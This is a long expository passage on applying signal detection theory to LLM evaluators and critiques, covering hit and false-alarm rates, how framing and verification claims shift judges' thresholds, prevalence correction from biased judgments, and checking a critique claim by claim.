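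Each recommendation appeared in four versions. The first had no account, and the second had a four-step summary. The third had a detailed account that went through the requirements one by one and declared each satisfied. The fourth added a claim to have re-examined one particular requirement. In the flawed recommendations, this was the requirement that the restaurant failed to meet. The researchers wrote the accounts from templates, so the accounts reflected no actual checking. They also varied whether each excerpt included the name of the restaurant it described. Five models judged every combination three times, for a total of 5 × 19 × 2 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 4,560 judgments, of which 4,551 were usable.

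With unlabelled excerpts, the five models together produced these results:

| Account | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 80% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Four-step summary | 99% | 50% | 75% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 100% | 60% | 70% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed, with extra claim | 100% | 60% | 70% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

The models still caught nearly every flawed recommendation when given the accounts, and in 98% of those cases they named the requirement it actually broke. But they rejected more of the correct recommendations as the accounts became more detailed. Chen and colleagues attribute this to claims of verification rather than length, since the longest account did no more harm than the detailed one. However, the longest account also contains the most explicit claim of verification, so the experiment doesn't show which feature of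 a detailed account matters.

The effect differed greatly between models. The false-alarm rates of the three open-weight models rose sharply:

| Model | Unlabelled excerpts: no account → longest account | Labelled excerpts: no account → longest account |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 58% → 96% | 25% → 65% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% → 75% | 26% → 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% → 58% | 5% → 30% |

The other two models were Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Their false-alarm rates rose only from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37% with unlabelled excerpts, and hardly rose with labelled ones. The reason for these small increases is unknown, because both models come from the same developer and differ from the open models in several ways.

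Labelling the excerpts, which takes little effort, cut the odds of a false alarm by about two-thirds. The models' stated reasons suggest why. In about 60% of false alarms without labels, the evaluator complained that it could not tell which restaurant a review described, and this complaint disappeared once the excerpts were labelled. In about half of the remaining false alarms, the evaluator treated a requirement as broken because no review confirmed it. These false alarms still became more common as the accounts grew more detailed, which is why the right-hand column of the table also rises.

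The experiment found that accounts do not hide errors, but every flawed recommendation came with a review that exposed the flaw. The result therefore shows only that a confident account doesn't make these models ignore evidence in plain view. If a mistake were buried in a report's calculations, a claim to have checked the figures might well make an evaluator check them less carefully.

### Where the theory fits language models less well

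Chen and colleagues' results also illustrate a problem with extreme rates. When an evaluator catches every flaw, *H* is 1 and z(1) is infinite, so the formula for d′ gives no usable answer. The usual fix is the log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of trials of each kind. *Rhythmic Modulation of Visual Perception by Continuous Rhythmic Auditory Stimulation* applies this correction in an experiment on human vision. An alternative is to limit the rates to between 0.01 and 0.99, as in *How biological attention mechanisms improve task performance in a large-scale visual system*.

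The choice between these corrections can reverse a conclusion about d′. Each row of the first table for the restaurant experiment covers 285 flawed recommendations. With a detailed account, the models caught all 285, which the log-linear correction turns into 285.5/286, or 0.998. With this correction, d′ rises from 2.42 without an account to 2.66 with a detailed one. Capping the rates instead makes d′ fall from about 2.5 to about 2.1 on the same data. The criterion becomes more negative with both corrections.

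The problem is worse for Qwen3-Next. Chen and colleagues say that d′ does not collapse, but their figures imply that this model's d′ falls from about 2.2 without an account to about 0.6 with the longest one. They report *c* values of −1.29 and −2.05 for these conditions, with false-alarm rates of 58% and 96%. The fall may not be real, because each condition had only 57 flawed recommendations. The corrected hit rate therefore can't exceed 57.5/58, and the estimate of d′ has to drop as the false-alarm rate approaches 100%. A model with unchanged sensitivity and a lower threshold would also have caught practically all 57. The experiment therefore shows that detailed accounts raised this model's false alarms, but not that they moved only its threshold. Errors subtle enough for the model to miss some of them would give a clearer answer.

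The assumption that both curves have the same spread is also doubtful. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) had three small models answer factual questions over 168,000 trials. The signal was a correct answer, and the evidence was the probability the model assigned to its own answer. If the two curves had the same spread, a plot of z(*H*) against z(*FA*) would be a line with a slope of 1. The slope was below 1 in all 42 conditions, and usually between 0.5 and 0.65 for the two models with instruction training, so the evidence varied more among correct answers than among wrong ones.

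Unequal spreads can make a pure change of threshold look like a change in sensitivity. Suppose the evidence for flawed passages is more variable than for sound ones, perhaps because some flaws are blatant and others subtle, and that the slope is 0.6. Keep the neutral framing at 80% hits and 20% false alarms, and move only the threshold until the false-alarm rates match the other two framings. The hit rate is then 64% at the flattering threshold and 91% at the harsh one. The standard formula gives a d′ of 2.0 for the flattering framing and 1.4 for the harsh one, as if flattery had made the model more perceptive. Cacioli uses a measure called d_a, which allows for the difference in spread. Its standard form is:

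**d_a = √(2/(1 + *s*²)) × [z(*H*) − *s* × z(*FA*)]**

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the evidence for sound passages divided by that for flawed ones, which is also the slope of the line. (Cacioli's paper prints *s* in front of z(*H*), which doesn't fit this definition.) With *s* = 0.6, d_a is 1.63 under all three framings, as it should be. When *s* = 1, the formula reduces to d′. Estimating *s* requires at least two framings, because it takes two points to draw a line. Cacioli's slopes describe right and wrong answers to trivia questions, so the slope for flawed and sound passages might be quite different.

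Cacioli's main question was whether a model's temperature, its randomness setting, works like a threshold. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 2.0 moved *c*, but it also raised sensitivity in every model on both sets of questions. Cacioli measured sensitivity by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has more evidence behind it than a randomly chosen wrong one, and it rose by between 0.07 and 0.15. The models had not become more knowledgeable, and in one of them accuracy fell from 59% to 34%. The temperature changed the answers as well as the probabilities attached to them. A threshold is supposed to act on evidence that is already fixed, but a model that writes a critique produces part of its evidence as it writes.

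Cacioli also tried system prompts that urged caution. These moved *c* by 0.11 at most and lowered d_a by 0.11 to 0.25, the reverse of what Gupta and Tanwisuth found. All three models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger models may follow such instructions more cleanly. Still, telling a model to be careful may change more than its threshold.

A passage has many features, and a request can change which of them count as signs of a flaw. This conflicts with the theory's most basic assumption, that the evidence is a single number that framing leaves unchanged. One sign of such a change would be a negative d′, which means that sound passages look worse to the evaluator than flawed ones. Moving a threshold can't produce a negative d′, because it doesn't change the order of the passages. Laubrock found several such cases. On newspaper articles, one version of Qwen3 8B had a d′ of −1.01,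 so it judged human articles to be more AI-like than the AI ones. Models in the study tended to treat long words and formal style as signs of AI, although in one collection of short chat messages those features pointed the other way. A harsh request could similarly distort a critique if it led a model to treat plain writing as a sign of shallow thinking.

### Telling the two kinds of change apart

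The hit rate alone can't show what a framing has changed. In this invented comparison, two of the framings bring out 90% of the flaws:

| Request | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Asks the model to be demanding | 90% | 34% | 1.69 | −0.43 |
| Adds a list of common errors | 90% | 20% | 2.12 | −0.22 |
| Adds a long irrelevant story | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 |

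The demanding request only lowers the model's threshold for reporting a flaw. The list of common errors helps the model detect flaws and also makes it somewhat more likely to object, while the irrelevant story makes its judgment worse. Only the false-alarm rate distinguishes these cases, so the test needs passages known to be sound as well as passages known to be flawed.

Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, ran a test of this kind. They collected 929 mathematical solutions that human annotators had marked correct and 929 marked incorrect, with the same mix of sources in both groups. Three models checked solutions under five wordings of the request. In some conversations, the model had already checked and repaired an unrelated solution, but the request itself was identical.

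This earlier exchange lowered the false-alarm rate in all 15 combinations of model and wording, by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points compared with an equally long exchange about something else. Under the main wording, Ministral 3 14B's false-alarm rate fell from 69.1% with no earlier exchange to 62.6% with this one, and its hit rate fell from 96.9% to 95.7%. With these rates, *c* rises from −1.18 to −1.02 and d′ goes from 1.37 to 1.40, so Ministral had become slightly less ready to object and was no better at finding errors. *c* moved towards leniency in all 15 combinations, and this shift passed a strict statistical test in 13 of them, while the change in d′ passed in none.

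That doesn't prove that d′ stayed the same. Both formulas combine z(*H*) and z(*FA*), but the formula for *c* halves the result, so when the two rates come from separate samples, the standard error of d′ is twice that of *c*. A change in d′ therefore has to be twice as large as a change in *c* to be detected. Also, 13 of the 15 estimates pointed to a small improvement.

The same problem is severe for anyone testing a single report. With 20 flawed and 80 sound passages, the difference between the neutral and harsh framings has a standard error of about 0.3 for *c* and about 0.6 for d′. The shift of 0.8 in *c* would be clear enough, but we could be confident of a change in d′ only if it were about 1.2 or more. With 1,000 passages of each kind, the standard error for d′ falls to about 0.1.

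The measured false-alarm rate also depends on the answer key. Mazaheri and Mazaheri examined 50 of Ministral's false alarms by hand and judged 41 plainly wrong. Eight were defensible under a stricter reading of the solution, and one probably exposed a mistake in the key. An essay or a policy report leaves much more room for defensible objections than a mathematical solution does, so more of the objections counted as false alarms will deserve attention.

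*c* also includes any bias the model has toward answering "yes" or "no". The pairs of opposite questions used earlier to measure inconsistency can separate this bias from a real reluctance to object. Suppose that *c* is +0.5 when the question is "Is this passage flawed?" and −0.1 when it is "Is this passage sound?", counting "no" as the objection in the second version. A bias toward "no" raises the first figure and lowers the second by the same amount. The average, +0.2, is therefore the real threshold, and half the difference, 0.3, is the bias toward "no". Dong and colleagues did this for 16 models that had to say whether an action was worthwhile. Four seemed reluctant to act mainly because they were biased toward "no", while the other twelve remained reluctant after the correction.

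### What moving the threshold can repair

If a framing has changed only the model's threshold for reporting flaws, the reader can correct for it by moving the threshold back. A reader of the harsh critique could ask the model to rate the strength of each objection, then drop the weakest, using test passages to find the cut-off that brings false alarms down to 20%. The remaining objections would still identify about 80% of the flaws, as under the neutral framing. The flattering critique is harder to correct because the missing objections were never written down. Its reader would have to ask the model to rate every passage, including those it didn't comment on.

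This works only if the ratings follow the evidence. In the restaurant experiment, the models also stated their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Qwen3-Next averaged 94.4 when it wrongly rejected a correct recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one, so setting aside its low-confidence verdicts would remove very few false alarms. For Gemma 3 the averages were 75.6 and 91.3, so the same filter could remove more of its false alarms.

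Moving the threshold cannot make up for lost sensitivity. Under the request with the irrelevant story, d′ is 1.05. Raising the threshold until the false-alarm rate is back to 20% leaves a hit rate of only 58%, and lowering it until the hit rate is back to 80% raises the false-alarm rate to 42%. The best threshold depends on which error is worse, but no threshold restores both original rates. To recover the lost sensitivity, the evaluator needs a clearer request, more information or greater ability. The labels on the restaurant reviews may have increased sensitivity by giving the models information about the evidence that they could not get any other way.

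Dong and colleagues compared the two kinds of improvement. They trained four models on questions such as whether to use a humidifier in a very dry room. One form of training made the models readier to say yes, with no significant change in sensitivity. All four had been too reluctant, and their accuracy on new questions rose by one to five percentage points. On other tests, the same training usually reduced accuracy where a model was already too ready to act. Training on the correct answers both raised sensitivity and moved the threshold, and accuracy on new questions rose by 17 to 24 points. The gain in sensitivity did not carry over to other kinds of question.

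## Working back from a biased report to the truth

A biased evaluator is still useful to someone who knows its hit rate and false-alarm rate. With these two rates, a writer can work out how likely a single objection is to be right, and a pipeline operator can estimate how many flaws a large batch of work contains. Measuring the rates in the first place is usually the hard part.

### What one objection is worth

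Before anyone reads a critique, the odds that a given passage in the 100-passage report is flawed are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Under the harsh framing, the evaluator objects to 95% of the flawed passages and 47.5% of the sound ones, so a flawed passage is twice as likely as a sound one to draw an objection. This ratio, *H*/*FA*, is called the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies the earlier odds by it:

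**odds after an objection = odds before × *H*/*FA***

Let *θ* be the share of passages that are flawed. Then *θH* of all passages are flawed and draw an objection, and (1 − *θ*)*FA* are sound but draw one anyway. Dividing the first share by the second gives the formula for the odds that an objection is right. For the harsh framing, the odds are 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, which is a probability of 0.5/1.5, or 33%. This matches the direct count, in which 19 of the 57 objections are right.

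The evaluator's silence is also evidence. Its likelihood ratio is (1 − *H*)/(1 − *FA*), which is below 1 for any evaluator that does better than chance.

| Framing | Likelihood ratio of an objection | Chance of a flaw after an objection | Likelihood ratio of silence | Chance of a flaw after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 10 | 71% | 0.53 | 12% |
| Neutral | 4 | 50% | 0.25 | 6% |
| Harsh | 2 | 33% | 0.10 | 2% |

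Feedback is most informative when it goes against the evaluator's bias, as when a lenient evaluator objects or a severe one stays silent. Under the flattering framing, an objection multiplies the odds of a flaw by ten, while silence only about halves them. Under the harsh framing, an objection only doubles the odds, while silence divides them by more than ten.

The answer also depends on the quality of the work. If only 5 of the 100 passages were flawed, an objection would be right 34% of the time under the flattering framing and 10% under the harsh one. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example. In it, 14 LLMs checked comments that LLMs had written on students' Python programs. Most of the checkers approved more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected less than 25% of the invalid ones. At exactly 96% and 25%, a rejection has a likelihood ratio of 0.25/0.04,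 or about 6. But only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid, so even a rejection from such a lenient checker would be right only about a third of the time. Its approval would lower the chance that a comment is invalid only from 7.5% to 6%.

These percentages are averages over all of an evaluator's objections, and strong objections may deserve more trust than weak ones. Suppose the 14 strongest objections in the harsh critique are the same 14 that the flattering framing would have produced. Ten of them are right, but only nine of the other 43 (21%) are. A passage picked at random has a 20% chance of being flawed, so the writer learns almost nothing from those 43 objections.

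### When a biased adviser is the more useful one

The political scientist Randall Calvert (1985) argued in *The value of biased information* that a rational decision maker can have good reason to consult an adviser who shares their leaning. Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone (2014) explain why in *Media Bias in the Marketplace*. Advice is useful only if it can change the decision, so the best source depends on what the decision maker would do without it.

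A writer who thinks a needless rewrite is as bad as a missed flaw will rewrite a passage only if it is more likely than not to be flawed. Without advice, this writer leaves everything alone and misses all 20 flaws. With the flattering critique, the writer makes 14 mistakes, missing ten flaws and rewriting four passages needlessly. The harsh critique doesn't help, because its objections raise the chance of a flaw to only 33%, so the writer would still leave every passage alone.

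Now suppose the report is a safety manual, and a missed flaw is nine times as bad as a needless rewrite. This writer should rewrite any passage with more than a 10% chance of being flawed, and without advice would rewrite all 100, 80 of them needlessly. The harsh critique lets the writer leave 43 passages alone, one of which is flawed. With 38 needless rewrites and one missed flaw, the total harm, counted in needless rewrites, falls from 80 to 38 + 9 = 47. The flattering critique doesn't help this writer, because passages it doesn't mention still have a 12% chance of being flawed and should be rewritten anyway.

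In both cases the better critic leans towards what the writer would have done anyway. Letterie and Swank's *Learning and signalling by advisor selection* (1997) reaches a similar result for a policy maker deciding whether to start a project. If she wants only information, her best adviser is exactly as favourable to the project as she is. She ignores an adviser who is too strongly opposed, because his "no" would not change her mind.

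People often consult the less useful of two biased experts. In Montanari and Nunnari's *Audi Alteram Partem* (2024), 201 people guessed the colour of a ball drawn from an urn after consulting one of two experts. The "blue" expert always recognised a blue ball but also called 70% of red balls blue. The "red" expert always recognised a red ball but also called 30% of blue balls red. When 80% of the balls were blue, the red expert was useless, because a ball that expert called red was still more likely to be blue (0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 against 0.2). The best guess was blue whatever the red expert said, and it was right 80% of the time. Following the blue expert would have been right 86% of the time, because any ball that expert called red was red. But participants chose the blue expert in only 24.3% of decisions, about as rarely as when 60% of the balls were blue and the red expert was the better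 choice (24.0%). They seem to have picked the expert with the lower error rate, 30% rather than 70%, and paid little attention to how many of the balls were blue.

The advice reverses for a source that leaves things out but never says anything false. A writer who believes a passage is sound will change it only if a critic reports a flaw, so the more useful of two truthful critics is the one more willing to report flaws. Charness, Oprea and Yuksel (2018), in *How Do People Choose Between Biased Information Sources?*, tested both kinds of bias. People who chose the better source improved their guesses about seven times as much as people who chose the worse one, and a common mistake was always choosing the source that leaned towards their existing belief. Combining several sources can also change which ones are most useful. Kesavareddigari (2020), in *Optimal Decisions of a Rational Agent in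 the Presence of Biased Information*, found that expected error was smallest with sources biased against the more likely outcome.

### When the evaluator wants to be believed

Some biases are easy to undo. If an evaluator always adds two points to the score, a reader who knows this can subtract them, as Gentzkow and colleagues note for news reports that shift the truth by a constant. If the scale stops at 10, the reader can't fully correct the top scores, because work that deserves an 8, 9 or 10 would get a 10 in each case.

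The problem is harder if the evaluator expects the reader to correct for its bias and chooses its words accordingly. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed this situation for any informed sender whose interests differ from the receiver's. Suppose an evaluator scores reports whose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 10, and wants the reader's estimate to be one point above the truth. If the reader believed the scores, the evaluator would add a point. If the reader subtracted a point to correct for this, the evaluator would add two, so no exact score can remain credible.

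A vaguer report can. Let the evaluator say "weak" when the quality is below some cut-off *x* and "good" otherwise. On hearing "weak" the reader estimates *x*/2, the middle of that range, and on hearing "good" the reader estimates (*x* + 10)/2. At the cut-off itself, the evaluator must be indifferent between the two words. It wants an estimate of *x* + 1, so if it dislikes overshooting and undershooting equally, *x* + 1 must lie halfway between the two estimates:

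***x* + 1 = *x*/2 + 2.5, so *x* = 3**

"Weak" then means anything from 0 to 3 and "good" anything from 3 to 10. With a bias of *b* points instead of one, the cut-off is 5 − 2*b*, so the "good" category grows with the bias and covers the whole scale at 2.5 points. Crawford and Sobel showed that, in general, the sender reveals only which interval the truth lies in, and that the report can be more informative when the two parties' interests are closer. In *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, Kono and Kandori (2021) repaired errors in the proof but confirmed the theorem.

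At the extreme, the message has no connection with the truth, which economists call a babbling equilibrium. According to the lecture notes *Cheap Talk* (2024), from MIT OpenCourseWare, this is the only possible outcome if the sender wants the same action from the receiver whatever the truth is. An evaluator that wanted every report accepted would be such a sender.

It isn't clear how far this theory applies to language models. A model that gives higher scores to anyone who sounds proud of their work may have a fixed bias, which a reader can measure and subtract. Training on users' approval could make the model more like Crawford and Sobel's sender, because it rewards the model for its effect on the reader.

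Whatever the cause, a reader can learn nothing about the work from a report that no longer depends on it. This happens when *H* = *FA*. For example, an evaluator that objects to 30% of flawed passages and 30% of sound ones has a likelihood ratio of 1, so its objections don't change the odds that a passage is flawed. An evaluator that objects to everything or to nothing is equally uninformative. The friendly tone described earlier, which hardly varied with students' grades, is nearly as uninformative. Knowing the size of such a bias doesn't help, because correcting for it can't restore the missing information. A reader can detect the problem by giving the evaluator pieces of work of known and very different quality and checking whether its reports differ.

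### Counting flaws across many reports

A pipeline's operators may care less about any one passage than about the share of passages that are flawed, perhaps to compare this month's reports with last month's. The share that draws an objection is a poor estimate. Under the harsh framing it is 57%, almost three times the true figure. But those objections come from only two sources, flawed passages that the evaluator catches and sound passages that it wrongly criticises. If *p* is the share of passages that draw an objection, then:

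***p* = *Hθ* + *FA*(1 − *θ*)**

Solving for *θ* gives:

***θ* = (*p* − *FA*)/(*H* − *FA*)**

For the harsh framing, this is (0.57 − 0.475)/(0.95 − 0.475) = 0.095/0.475, or 20%. The neutral and flattering framings, with objection rates of 32% and 14%, also give 20%.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) as a way to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Epidemiologists usually write it using the test's "sensitivity", which here means the hit rate, not d′, and its "specificity", which is 1 − *FA*. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula for LLM judges.

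The result had to be exactly 20% because both rates came from the same 100 passages. In real use, the rates come from work that has already been checked, and *p* comes from new work. If the harsh request drew objections to 62% of the passages in a new batch, the corrected estimate would be (0.62 − 0.475)/0.475, or about 31%. The correction doesn't show which passages make up that 31%, so it is of little direct use to a writer, but it does give the starting odds for judging a single objection. In this batch, an objection under the harsh framing would be right about 47% of the time instead of 33%.

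Kim and colleagues used the correction in their study of AI reviewers, to estimate how often two reviewers of a paper had made similar criticisms. GPT-5.4 classified 65,704 pairs as similar or dissimilar. In an earlier test, it had recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. Its three errors on the dissimilar pairs amount to a false-alarm rate of 3.2%, which would produce more false matches than true ones if only 2% of all pairs were similar.

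### Where the error rates come from

One way to measure an evaluator's error rates is to plant errors in a text that experts have checked, for example by changing a figure or reversing a comparison, and count how many the evaluator notices. If the unchanged passages are sound, the share of them that the evaluator flags is the false-alarm rate.

Zhu similarly built a test with known answers, writing 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten points that it might contain. Where an answer omitted a point, Zhu usually included a sentence on the same subject that didn't make the point. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, accepted 10.4% of the missing points and rejected 0.1% of the points that were present. This judge is lenient, and its rejections, which have a likelihood ratio of about 900, deserve great trust. That ratio is very uncertain because the true rate of wrong rejections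 could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 0.3%, and at 0.3% the ratio would be about 300.

Planted errors can be easier to find than natural ones. On an earlier and easier version of Zhu's test, judges from the same model family made practically no mistakes, so anyone using that version would have concluded that the judge needed no correction. The judge's mistakes also cluster. In the final version, five of the 130 checklist points accounted for 25 of its 85 mistakes, so the average rates are a poor guide to its accuracy on any one point.

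The alternative is to have experts label real work. This captures natural flaws but is slow. Jain and colleagues estimate that labelling five models' comments took 200 hours. The experts must also work independently of the evaluator. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checked an LLM judge against human labels, but its labelling form showed people the judge's verdict. This may have biased their labels towards that verdict and made the judge look more accurate than it was.

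### How small samples widen the result

A small set of checked passages leaves the corrected estimate very uncertain. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues illustrate this with rapid HIV tests in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. Of 225 pregnant women in East Africa, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. In an earlier study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections and correctly cleared 31 of 32 uninfected women. The corrected estimate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with anything from no infections to nearly 10%. About four-fifths of the variance comes from having only 32 uninfected women in the earlier study.

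Their formula for the variance also applies to critiques:

**variance = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *θ*²*H*(1 − *H*)/*m* + (1 − *θ*)²*FA*(1 − *FA*)/*r*]/(*H* − *FA*)²**

Here *n* is the number of new passages, and *m* and *r* are the numbers of flawed and sound passages used to measure the rates. The next table shows the 95% margin of error when the true share of flawed passages is 20% and the evaluator judges 10,000 new passages.

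| Framing | *H* − *FA* | Rates from 20 flawed and 80 sound passages | Rates from 200 flawed and 800 sound passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 0.45 | ±13 points | ±4 points |
| Neutral | 0.60 | ±13 points | ±4 points |
| Harsh | 0.475 | ±19 points | ±6 points |

With the smaller sample, judging a million new passages instead of 10,000 would hardly narrow these margins, but more expert labels would. For the harsh framing, over 90% of the variance comes from uncertainty about the false-alarm rate, so an expert's time is best spent labelling sound passages. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a way to divide the labelling effort on this principle.

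The formula also shows why weak evaluators are hard to correct. Dividing by *H* − *FA* magnifies every error in the measured rates, and the estimate breaks down as the two rates converge. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one dataset had only three labelled examples of one class, and three of its four corrected rates were below zero.

### When the rates no longer apply

The correction works only if the evaluator makes errors at the same rates on the new work as on the checked work. The number of flaws can differ, because the formula doesn't assume a value for *θ*. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tested this by changing the mix of good and bad answers in the checked set. The Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed within about 0.007 of the truth on average, while a rival method that calibrates the judge's numerical scores was off by up to 0.14. When the mix matched, the rival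 method's confidence intervals were about nine times narrower.

A change in the kind of flaw is more serious. An evaluator that detects every arithmetic slip but few gaps in reasoning will have a high hit rate on a set full of arithmetic slips, and that rate will be wrong for philosophy essays. A new version of the model can also change the rates.

A new prompt can also make the measured rates wrong. Suppose an operator measures the rates under the neutral framing, 80% and 20%, and applies them to critiques written under the harsh one. The estimate is (0.57 − 0.20)/0.60, or 62% flawed, which is worse than the uncorrected 57%. The same rates applied to the flattering critiques give (0.14 − 0.20)/0.60, or −10%. The operator can tell that something is wrong from the negative result, which is impossible, but would have no reason to suspect the 62%.

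The safest remedy for this problem is to label a random sample of the new work, because collecting more labels of the old kind doesn't solve it. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected the difference between two experimental conditions using rates from 288 checked responses. The interval ran from −0.146 to +0.197, so even the direction of the difference was unclear. A larger checked set would have narrowed the interval, but the correction would still have depended on those rates holding for the 300 responses of interest.

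### Correcting many lenient judges at once

Jain and colleagues extended the same idea to a group of judges. Each of their 14 models wrote comments on 366 faulty programs, and then all 14 judged every model's comments. This gives 196 approval rates, one for each pairing of writer and judge. Each rate should follow the equation used above for *p*, with approvals in place of objections. The 42 unknowns are each writer's share of valid comments and each judge's two error rates. Jain and colleagues searched for the values that best fit the 196 rates, with a penalty for departing from what human experts had already established.

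The method needs the experts' labels, even though there are far more observations than unknowns. Suppose a judge approves 95% of a writer's comments. The judge may be perfect, in which case 95% of the comments are valid. Or it may be lenient, approving every valid comment and four in five invalid ones, in which case only 75% are valid (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.95). Comparing many judges doesn't show which is true if they could all be lenient. With no human labels, the method's largest error was 15.8 percentage points. With labels for five writers, its error on a sixth averaged 1.2 points, compared with a largest error of 2.8 points for the best voting scheme.

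This result is good but less dramatic than it seems. Experts had labelled the work of only six writers, and for four of them the share of valid comments was between 92.8% and 93.5%. Predicting each writer's share from the average of the other five, without using the judges, would have given an average error of about 2.3 points. The method also assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every writer, which Jain and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption.

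### How many labels an evaluator can save

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids relying on old error rates. Experts label a random sample of the new work, and the evaluator judges both the sample and the rest. The estimate starts from the experts' figure and uses the evaluator only to adjust it. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives this version:

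**estimate = share of flaws in the sample + λ × (objection rate in the rest − objection rate in the sample)**

Suppose experts label 100 of 10,000 passages and find that 20 are flawed. Under the neutral framing, the evaluator objects to 32% of the sample and 36% of the rest, which suggests that the sample happened to contain slightly too few flaws. With λ = 1, the estimate rises from 20% to 24%. The best value of λ depends on how closely objections track real flaws, and here it is about 0.44, which gives 21.8%. The evaluator's bias cancels out because it affects both objection rates equally. If the objections don't track real flaws at all, the best λ is close to zero and the estimate stays close to the experts' 20%.

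The Rogan–Gladen formula would give 27% for the same data. It uses the sample only to estimate error rates and treats the rise from 32% to 36% as real. Prediction-powered inference assumes that the sample was drawn at random from the batch, so it attributes most of that rise to chance. It is therefore the better choice when the sample is random, but the wrong one when the labels come from last year's reports.

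The gain in precision depends on the correlation *ρ* between objections and flaws. If the evaluator judges a very large number of passages, the number of expert labels needed for a given precision falls by a fraction *ρ*². The reduction is 26% for the neutral framing, 27% for the flattering one and 15% for the harsh one. With the neutral critiques, 100 expert labels therefore give about the same precision as 136 labels alone.

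*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of removing the judge's bias can cut the number of expert labels by more than half. This limit applies to the 100-passage report, where the author got 80 passages right and the neutral evaluator also judges 80 correctly. The most useful evaluator with 20 mistakes would catch all 20 flaws and object to 20 sound passages, and even it would save only 37.5% of the labels. If a share *q* of the passages is flawed, the saving from such an evaluator is (1 − 2*q*)/(2 − 2*q*), which approaches one half as flaws become rarer but never reaches it.

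The limit matters most for the newest models, because the available judges may be no better than the model under test. An evaluator that is clearly more accurate than the author can reduce the number of labels needed by much more. One that caught 18 of the 20 flaws and made only three false complaints would reduce it by about 72%.

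## Checking criticism one claim at a time

Error rates describe an evaluator's objections on average, but a writer can check whether a particular objection is true by comparing it with the work. Because a critique mixes checkable statements with opinion and emphasis, the writer first splits it into claims and removes the evaluative wording. The writer then identifies each claim's target and evidence, checks the claim against the work, and only then judges how much it matters.

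### Working through one paragraph

Return to the proposal for Sunday opening at a town library, which compares visits in July with those in January and gives staff costs on page two. Suppose it also describes an increase from 1,200 to 1,500 visits as "a 30% rise". Asked to expose everything wrong with it, a model writes:

> This is an embarrassingly careless proposal. Its central comparison is worthless because it sets a July trial against the previous January, and the author cannot even calculate a percentage. Incredibly, the proposal ignores the cost of extra staff. Other towns have already tried Sunday opening without attracting new readers, and the prose is lifeless.

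Splitting the paragraph yields five claims. The opening sentence condemns the whole proposal without identifying a fault, so it isn't one of them. The second sentence contains two, because the comparison could be unsound even if the percentage were right. A person can do this in a minute, but software makes mistakes. *PRISM* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to pick out the flaws alleged in reviews of machine-learning papers. When researchers audited the results, 90% of the extracted items were genuine criticisms, but the model had missed something important in a quarter of the reviews.

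The next step is to remove the evaluative wording. The complaint about a "worthless" comparison becomes "The proposal compares a July trial with the previous January." In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) gave a model useful rules for this: keep every technical point, use at most 25 words for each, and delete any overall verdict and words such as "severe", "minor" and "excellent". But a word that changes the meaning of the claim has to stay. "Ignores the cost" means the proposal leaves the cost out, and softening it to "says little about the cost" would turn a false claim into one that might be true.

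Stripping the wording helps because both readers and models can mistake confidence for evidence. *Style over Substance?* (2026) reports that LLM reviewers strongly preferred papers rewritten in more confident language, often by enough to change the decision to accept or reject. A model that checks a confident critique might make the same mistake.

Kim and colleagues divide each criticism into a target, the criticism itself and the evidence for it. If one reviewer says that Figure 2 lacks error bars and another dislikes its colours, they share a target but make different criticisms. It also helps to ask at this point what could settle the claim. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, sorted reviewers' claims by whether the answer lay in the paper, in the research literature, in the outside world or nowhere. For the library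 proposal, the whole procedure gives this result:

| Neutral claim | Target | What could settle it | Result | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The proposal compares July with January | Trial figures | The proposal | True | High |
| The percentage is wrong | "A 30% rise" | Arithmetic | True: 300/1,200 is 25% | Low |
| The proposal omits staff costs | Whole proposal | The proposal | False: see page two | None |
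| Other towns gained no new readers | Expected benefit | Outside sources | Unknown | High if true |
| The prose is lifeless | None named | Nothing | No check possible | A matter of taste |

A reader can judge how important a fault is by asking what would change if the writer fixed it. Replacing January with the previous July could overturn the main argument, while correcting 30% to 25% changes one number. The critique's emphasis is a poor guide to importance, since its most indignant word, "Incredibly", introduces the one claim that is plainly false.

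### Choosing the right check

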